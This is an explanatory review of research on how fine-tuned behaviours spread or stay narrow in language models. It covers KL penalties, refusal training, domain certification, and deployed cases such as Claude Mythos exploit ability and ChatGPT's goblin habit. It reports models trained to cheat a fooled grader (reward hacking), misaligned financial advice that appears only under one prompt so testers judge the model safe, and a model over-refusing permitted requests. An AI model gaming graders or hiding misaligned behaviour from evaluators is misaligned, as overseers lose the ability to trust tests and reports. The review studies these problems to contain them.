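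Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant, which also influences how it plays every other character. In their account, training in a context close to the default changes this shared persona, so the trained behavior spreads to other contexts, while training in a more distant context mostly affects behavior in that context. To measure distance, they gave each model 10,000 web passages under each system prompt before any fine-tuning, averaged the activity in its middle layers, and compared that average with the one they got without a system prompt.

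The further a context was from the default, the narrower the learned behavior tended to be. Averaged over the four behaviors, the correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. A developer could use distance to help choose between contexts, but not to predict how far a behavior will spread.

Unusual prompts could differ from ordinary ones in other ways that matter, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They first trained a model under the playful-mentor prompt to respond to ordinary web text as it would with no system prompt. They then taught it to cheat on coding tests under the mentor prompt. Narrowness was −0.1 points, compared with 18.5 without the earlier training. It fell in all nine combinations of prompt and behavior they tried.

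Earlier training for some other purpose can have the same effect. A model was first taught to mention goblins with no system prompt, and later learned flattery under other prompts. The earlier training reduced the narrowness of the flattery from 20.7 to 7.4 points. A company that specialises a model someone else has already fine-tuned may therefore find its own training harder to contain, and would not be able to tell why from its own data.

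### Penalising changes outside the job

The usual KL penalty discourages a model from changing its answers to the training prompts, which are the prompts where a developer wants change. Zhao and colleagues instead apply the penalty where the developer wants no change. For supervised fine-tuning, the training loss becomes

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + average over x of KL( f₀(· | default, x) ‖ f_θ(· | default, x) )

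The first term trains the model to show the behavior in the training context. The second increases the loss when the new model f_θ and the original f₀ give different answers to requests x without a system prompt. The table lists how often, in per cent, models trained with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" showed each behavior, and the resulting narrowness.

| Model and behavior | Penalty | Training context | Other contexts | Narrowness |
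| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, goblins | No | 56.0 | 39.4 | 16.6 |
| Qwen, goblins | Yes | 61.0 | 4.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, cheating | No | 69.0 | 69.5 | −0.5 |
| Qwen, cheating | Yes | 74.2 | 10.7 | 63.5 |
| Llama, goblins | No | 60.1 | 50.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama, goblins | Yes | 64.0 | 6.1 | 57.9 |
| Llama, cheating | No | 87.9 | 87.1 | 0.8 |
| Llama, cheating | Yes | 86.7 | 24.5 | 62.2 |

The penalty applied only in the default context, but cheating also became much rarer under prompts not used in training, as the idea of a shared persona predicts. Llama still cheated under those prompts about a quarter of the time.

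This is confined expression, the weakest kind of limit, in which the model still has the behavior but mostly shows it in one context. Another test used Llama trained on risky financial advice under odd system prompts, such as one giving a session number. With the penalty, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions about 60% to 69% of the time under its training prompt, and less than 5% of the time under others. A tester who didn't know the training prompt would probably have thought the model fairly safe. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites similar findings for several remedies that appear to remove emergent misalignment but can leave it dependent on context.

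The penalty did more in reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that it could fool. Without the penalty, the model cheated on 42% to 55% of problems, depending on the system prompt. It cheated on 54% even when the prompt told it not to. With the penalty, it cheated on at most 0.2% under any of the four prompts, including the training prompt, where the penalty doesn't apply. Their explanation, which is in effect the coverage condition, is that the penalty made the model less likely to discover cheating, so reward rarely reinforced it.

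An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but the model learned little. Under the training prompt, accuracy rose from 38.0% to 40.7% with the ordinary penalty, 44.2% with the new one and 45.4% with none. These differences are small given that the test had only 150 problems and repeated runs varied by several points. With no system prompt, reinforcement learning without a penalty didn't improve accuracy. The drop in cheating is far too large to be noise, but there is weaker evidence that the new penalty preserves what the model learns.

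Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, found a similar trade-off with the ordinary penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad advice in one domain at a time and looked for ways to keep the bad advice within that domain. With medical data, a KL penalty on the training examples cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%, but it also cut bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%. Under the same penalty, a model trained on harmless arithmetic with swapped symbol meanings learned essentially nothing.

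The best method overall was to add 5% more training data, made up of ordinary requests with good answers. The examples were chosen so that an aligned model was much more likely to give those answers than misaligned models were. Across four domains, this cut misalignment on general questions by about 94% on average and left the in-domain behavior intact. Under the Bayesian account of fine-tuning, examples chosen this way should work well.

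Mukherjee and colleagues are more pessimistic. When they fine-tuned all of a model's layers, adjusting the training settings or adding regularization (penalties that restrain the training) generally did not reduce the spread of a behavior without also reducing how well the model learned it. Fine-tuning only the last three layers could avoid this tradeoff. Their finding fits the results for the ordinary KL penalty. The methods that did better added information about how the model should behave outside its job, either as extra examples or as a penalty on other prompts, so keeping a behavior narrow seems to require some broader data.

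### Training a model to refuse other work

A developer may also want a model to do only its job. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) gave models examples of permitted requests with normal answers and of forbidden requests with the answer "I cannot answer that." They then tested the models on kinds of request in neither set. In one experiment with Mistral-7B-Instruct, the permitted requests covered six kinds of language task, such as summarising, and the forbidden ones covered mathematics and programming. The table shows the percentage of requests the model refused.

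| Method | Permitted | Forbidden, familiar kinds | Forbidden, new kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System prompt only | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Circuit Breakers | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Classifier | 19 | 100 | 91 |

Fine-tuning worked well for refusing mathematics and programming requests but did worse than a plain system prompt on new kinds of request. The model had apparently learned to refuse mathematics specifically, whereas the developer needs it to refuse everything outside its job. When Yunis and colleagues included more kinds of forbidden task in the training examples, fine-tuning did much better, and they recommend it when varied examples are available.

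Circuit Breakers trains the model so that its internal activity on forbidden requests no longer resembles the original, which disrupts its answers. It needed fewer kinds of example but was hard to tune. The classifier is a small separate network that uses the model's internal activity to allow or block each request. It was the best at catching new kinds of request but also blocked nearly a fifth of permitted ones.

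In all of these cases, training restricted only what the model expressed. After fine-tuning on refusals, the model's internal activity differed from the original model's only near the end of the request, so it seems to process a forbidden question almost as before and then decline. The refusals may not last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that later fine-tuning on harmless data can erase a trained behavior while leaving the model's abilities intact.

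More capable models are better at keeping to a job described in a system prompt. In *OffTopicEval* (2025), Lei, Gumma and colleagues used system prompts to create 21 single-purpose assistants, such as one for scheduling medical appointments, and asked them thousands of factual questions on other subjects. Llama-3.3-70B refused 70% of these questions, but only 4% when they were disguised as relevant to the assistant's job. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused over 99% of both kinds, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused about 95%. GPT-5 refused 98% of the plain questions but 63% of the disguised ones. These models are more than a year old. Lei and colleagues also warn that a high score is necessary for safe use but not sufficient.

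The weaker models were capable of much of what they failed to do. When the researchers added a reminder of the system prompt after each question, Llama's refusals of disguised questions rose from 4% to 85%, and it still answered 98% of relevant ones. Evidently, Llama could already recognise most of the disguised questions. But the same reminder made Gemma-3-27B refuse most relevant questions as well.

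A gate outside the model can screen requests, so the restriction doesn't depend on the model refusing them. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) describes one built for Gemma 2 models using only examples of permitted requests. The gate records which features of the model's internal activity usually follow one another from layer to layer, and flags a request when the sequence is unusual. It detects off-topic requests well when their subject is clearly different from the permitted one, but poorly when the two are close. With the smaller model, its performance dropped sharply on a test with 150 finely divided kinds of request. Because the gate doesn't change the model, the restriction lasts only while the gate is in place.

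### A mathematical bound on off-topic answers

Refusal training and gates have been tested, but a new kind of request may still defeat them. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted a guarantee that holds for every possible prompt. Their system combines a capable general model, L, with a small guide model, G, which they train from scratch only on text from the permitted subject.

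The general model writes an answer y to a prompt x. If the answer is N tokens long, the system returns it only when

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

The developer chooses the number k. The test compares how likely the general model was to write the answer with how likely the guide would be to write it without a prompt. If the answer fails, the system tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

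The bound follows almost immediately. On any one attempt, the system returns a particular answer y with probability L(y | x) if y passes the test and with probability zero if it fails. If it passes, the test itself guarantees that L(y | x) is no more than 2^(kN) × G(y). With T attempts, the probability can be at most T times as large, so for the whole system M

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no wording of the question can raise the limit.

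As an invented example, take k = 3, T = 1 and answers of 20 tokens. An answer then passes only if the general model gives its tokens, on average, at most 2³ = 8 times the probability the guide gives them. Suppose the general model gives every token a probability of 0.5. For a medical answer, a guide trained on medicine might give each token 0.1. The ratio is 5, so the answer passes. For an answer about tax fraud, the guide might give each token 0.001. The ratio is 500, so the system blocks the answer. For any prompt, the probability that the system returns that exact answer is at most (8 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻⁴².

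Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a guide model about a fortieth of its size. The Llama model alone scored 73.4% on a medical benchmark. When they required a bound of 10⁻⁵ on the probability of each off-topic answer in their test set, the score fell to 66.7%, because the system also rejected some correct medical answers. With a bound of 10⁻¹⁰, it fell to 47.7%. The developer also has to train the guide model, run it on every answer, and generate new answers when earlier ones are rejected. Allowing more attempts recovers some good answers but loosens the bound.

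The guarantee applies to only one exact answer at a time. There are too many possible off-topic answers to list, and their small probabilities can add up. For example, a limit of 10⁻¹⁰ on each of a trillion answers limits their total probability only to 100, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. The researchers therefore certify only the worst case in a finite set of off-topic answers, and take that set to represent the rest.

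The guide is also never given the question. In an example from the paper, a tax assistant could tell someone to shower "once a year", because that phrase is normal in writing about tax returns. Even within the subject, the guide can't reliably distinguish good advice from bad. This would be a serious gap for a coding agent, since a harmful command may look as much like programming as a useful one.

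Domain certification confines what the system expresses, as refusal training does, but more firmly, because the bound on each answer holds against any prompt. The bound applies only to the whole system, so anyone with the general model's weights could avoid it by running that model without the guide. Only the guide is narrow in the way the original proposal intended, because its training left out other subjects. The system still needs the general model because the guide is much worse at answering medical questions.

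### Restricting the computation or the retraining

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, object that output filters and alignment training leave unwanted abilities in the weights. They propose to restrict how much of the network a request can use, following the security principle that each user should get only the access a task requires. They replace a weight matrix W with a sum of simple pieces in a fixed order and let the developer decide how many to use:

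W(g) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_gA_g

Each piece is a column B_i multiplied by a row A_i, and g sets how many pieces the model can use on a request. At the maximum g, the model has its full capability. At a lower g, some of its computations are unavailable, regardless of the prompt. The researchers fine-tune the pieces so that the model still works with fewer of them, and they report that they can suppress chosen abilities with limited damage to others.

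While the setting stays low, someone who can only send requests cannot elicit an ability that depends on the missing pieces. The developer, or anyone who obtains the full weights, can restore that ability by raising the setting. The order of the pieces has no obvious connection with subject matter, so using fewer of them may weaken the model in general before it makes it narrow.

Some researchers aim for the middle strength of limit, where recovering other abilities takes substantial effort, by making a model hard to fine-tune for new purposes. *SOPHON* (2024) trains a model to keep its performance on its original task but do badly on other tasks, even after someone fine-tunes it for them. This is difficult because the developer has to prepare for fine-tuning methods that nobody can fully predict.

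*Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026) describes a pretraining method meant to make a released model hard for others to fine-tune. The developer concentrates the training in a small part of the network and keeps that part secret. Anyone who doesn't know which part it is has to update the whole network, which makes fine-tuning unstable and produced little improvement in tests. The developer can still fine-tune the model normally because they know which part to update.

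This method deliberately preserves the pretrained model's usefulness, so it limits what other people can add without restricting what the model can already do. It could help protect a gap that a developer had created by filtering the pretraining data, but it would come too late for a model that has already learned broadly.

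## What deployed systems show

Most of the controlled experiments used small models, so the large models that companies deploy are a useful check on their results. However, companies disclose little about how they trained these models. For example, Moonshot AI did not disclose the training datasets or methods for Kimi K3 when it launched the model, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. A new model may also differ from the previous one in size, pretraining data and reinforcement learning all at once, and any of these could explain a change in its abilities. None of the cases below is a fully controlled comparison, though one comes fairly close.

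### Learning to use a computer

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes training it on only a few simple programs, including a calculator and a text editor. The company was surprised by how quickly the model generalized from these programs. The model could break a user's request into steps and carry them out, and it retried when it met an obstacle.

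For safety reasons, Anthropic gave the model no internet access during this training. It released the model with systems to steer it away from posting on social media and registering web domains, so Anthropic evidently didn't expect the training restriction to keep the model off the web.

Claude already had many of the skills it needed for computer use, since Anthropic had previously taught it to use software tools and interpret images. One skill it lacked was counting pixels accurately. Without this skill it had trouble placing the cursor, and Anthropic calls training in it critical. In Qu's terms, Anthropic supplied a missing component and some practice in combining it with the rest. Anthropic described computer use as mainly making it easier for AI systems to apply skills they already had.

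The new competence was broad but weak. Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks on which people generally score 70% to 75%. The next-best system of the same kind scored 7.7%. Claude couldn't yet drag or zoom, and during one demonstration it accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. The announcement includes no score from before the training and no separate scores for familiar and unfamiliar programs, so it doesn't show how much training on the calculator and the text editor contributed.

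Computer use has since improved greatly. VibeCodeHQ, a website about AI coding tools, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.5% on OSWorld in February 2026, about the same as the human baseline. The feature was a public beta in 2024, but according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation, developers no longer have to mark their requests as using a beta feature. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* describes agents that build applications and automate work across several technologies. But Anthropic may have trained the later models on many more programs, so this progress doesn't show how capable training on only the first few would have made them.

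### Hacking skill without hacking lessons

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is much better than its predecessors at writing exploits, programs that attack software through a flaw in it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and attribute them to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

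One of their tests used flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had turned the flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran the models on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-level scale of severity. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched targets.

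Outside evaluations support the claim that the model improved a great deal. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) called it a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* draws on about fifteen benchmarks and calls the model a major advance in exploit development. But neither evaluation can confirm Anthropic's explanation of where the ability came from.

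In that explanation, "did not explicitly train" rules out a deliberate course in hacking, but the training data could still have contained security material. Pretraining on the public web would normally include a lot of writing about software flaws, and ordinary collections of coding tasks may include security tasks that nobody chose in order to teach hacking.

The case of Mythos Preview suggests that training a coding model only on useful work may not keep it harmless. Carlini and colleagues report that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. This is plausible because someone repairing a flaw often has to work out how an attacker could trigger it. The case doesn't show that a coding environment alone would have had the same effect, since Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model and Anthropic attributes these gains to its reasoning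 and autonomy as well as its coding.

### Removing the security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot came closer to a controlled test with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The model steadily got better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training, although Moonshot had not set out to build a hacking model. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related content in its mid-training data (mid-training comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning) and to security tasks among its reinforcement-learning environments.

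Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, so it removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It then compared this filtered model with an unfiltered version. In each test task, the agent received a program, its source code and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and had to make the program run code the agent chose. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81% for the released model and 33.3% for the older Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

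The score rose by 57 points with the security data and by 48 points without it, so more than four fifths of the improvement remained without the material that seemed most responsible for it. The filter looks more effective when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Allowing three attempts also hides part of the loss. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the success rate on a single attempt would be about 54% with the security data and 43% without it.

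The filter probably came too late to do much more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* calls the model "a post-trained version of Kimi K3", which suggests that the company left K3's original pretraining unchanged. In the filtering experiments with small models, by contrast, researchers excluded a subject from the start. K3 could already solve a third of the exploit tasks, so general coding practice had an existing ability to strengthen. K3 also showed considerable ability in tests by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, completing an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

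The comparison has its own weaknesses. Moonshot designed the test, and its announcement includes no details of the training data or computing power, so outsiders can't check how closely the two versions matched in other respects. K3.1 Pro's reinforcement learning also covered hundreds of domains, any of which might have improved its hacking. The experiment therefore measures the effect of leaving one subject out of very broad training. A model trained only on, say, website design might have gained much less hacking ability.

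Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It did not claim to have made the model incapable of hacking, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

### Goblins outside their persona

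ChatGPT's tendency to mention goblins is the best-documented case of a disposition spreading in a deployed system. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included instructions to use playful language. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward meant to encourage this personality also favored metaphors about creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

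The habit was still concentrated where OpenAI had rewarded it. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. Yet OpenAI found that during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

These two findings are compatible. Suppose goblins appeared in 1% of Nerdy answers and 0.01% of others, and training multiplied both rates by five. The rates would rise to 5% and 0.05%. A tester who looked at the difference between the rates would call the habit narrow, while one who looked at how many times each rate had multiplied would say it had spread almost completely. In the simplified model by Cheng and colleagues, this pattern would mean that the two kinds of prompt overlap almost fully. A slight increase in a rare habit is harmless when the habit is mentioning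 goblins, but it might matter a lot if the habit were something like sabotaging code, given how many people use ChatGPT.

OpenAI also identified a second way the habit could spread. Developers often use a model's answers as examples for later supervised fine-tuning, and the company found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4 had. So a habit could spread between models through the data even if training had confined it to one persona. The measurements taken during training are good evidence that the habit also spread within a single model, but the increase from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could have come from either route or from some other change.

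In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress the habit in Codex, its coding agent. The instruction is easy to remove, and OpenAI published the commands for doing so.

### Why companies build so many environments

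Companies build training environments on a large scale, which suggests that practice on a calculator and a text editor is not enough to produce a competent computer user. The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a large system for generating examples of agents at work, followed by reinforcement learning in both real and synthetic environments. DeepSeek used 1,827 synthetic environments for DeepSeek-V3.2. By October 2026, Moonshot was training across "hundreds of downstream domains" at once and had built a shared platform just to check the quality of its environments.

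This looks like evidence that a model still has a lot to learn from its environments after broad pretraining. Microsoft AI (2026) takes that view of its model MAI-Thinking-1, saying that the stages before reinforcement learning give the model broad knowledge and make it competent at prediction, but don't specify how it should solve tasks that take many steps.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng makes the argument more generally in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. Ng accepts that language models are much more general than earlier systems, each of which could do only one task, such as predicting house prices or playing chess. But he argues that a model trained on the whole public web still struggles to use simple websites reliably. To fix this, developers may have to build many simulated environments in which the model repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. A typical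 person has read and practised far less, yet can generalize to a much wider range of tasks. If Ng is right, progress comes piecemeal, and a model trained in only a few environments would remain weak in most others.

Computer use has improved a lot since Anthropic's first attempt. This is consistent with the view of Ng, who expects this kind of laborious practice to produce steady progress.

Another explanation for building so many environments is that companies are paying for reliability rather than generality. Suppose an agent performs each step of an unfamiliar job correctly 95% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job. It will finish a 20-step job about 36% of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 99% raises this to about 82%. Both versions can usually do each step, but only the second is reliable enough to sell. A company would therefore have good reason to build environments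 for every important kind of work, even if training on the first few had already given the agent the general skill it needed for the rest.

The first version of Claude's computer use fits this explanation quite well, since it could attempt all sorts of tasks but usually failed. DeepSeek's comparison fits it less well, because training on varied synthetic tasks improved the model's use of unfamiliar tools when training on coding and search had not. The variety apparently added something that carried over to new settings. It is hard to separate the two explanations with ordinary test scores, because an unreliable agent and one that lacks a skill both fail. A company could learn more by giving the less-trained agent many attempts at each task in environments where it had never trained, as researchers have done with mathematics problems.

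An agent that succeeds 15% of the time is a poor product, but it may still be a safety risk if its user can keep trying. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, 20 attempts would produce at least one success 96% of the time. In practice the figure would be lower, because the agent would fail at some tasks however often it tried. Unreliability also gives more protection when failure has serious consequences for the user, such as a failed break-in that alerts the people defending the network.
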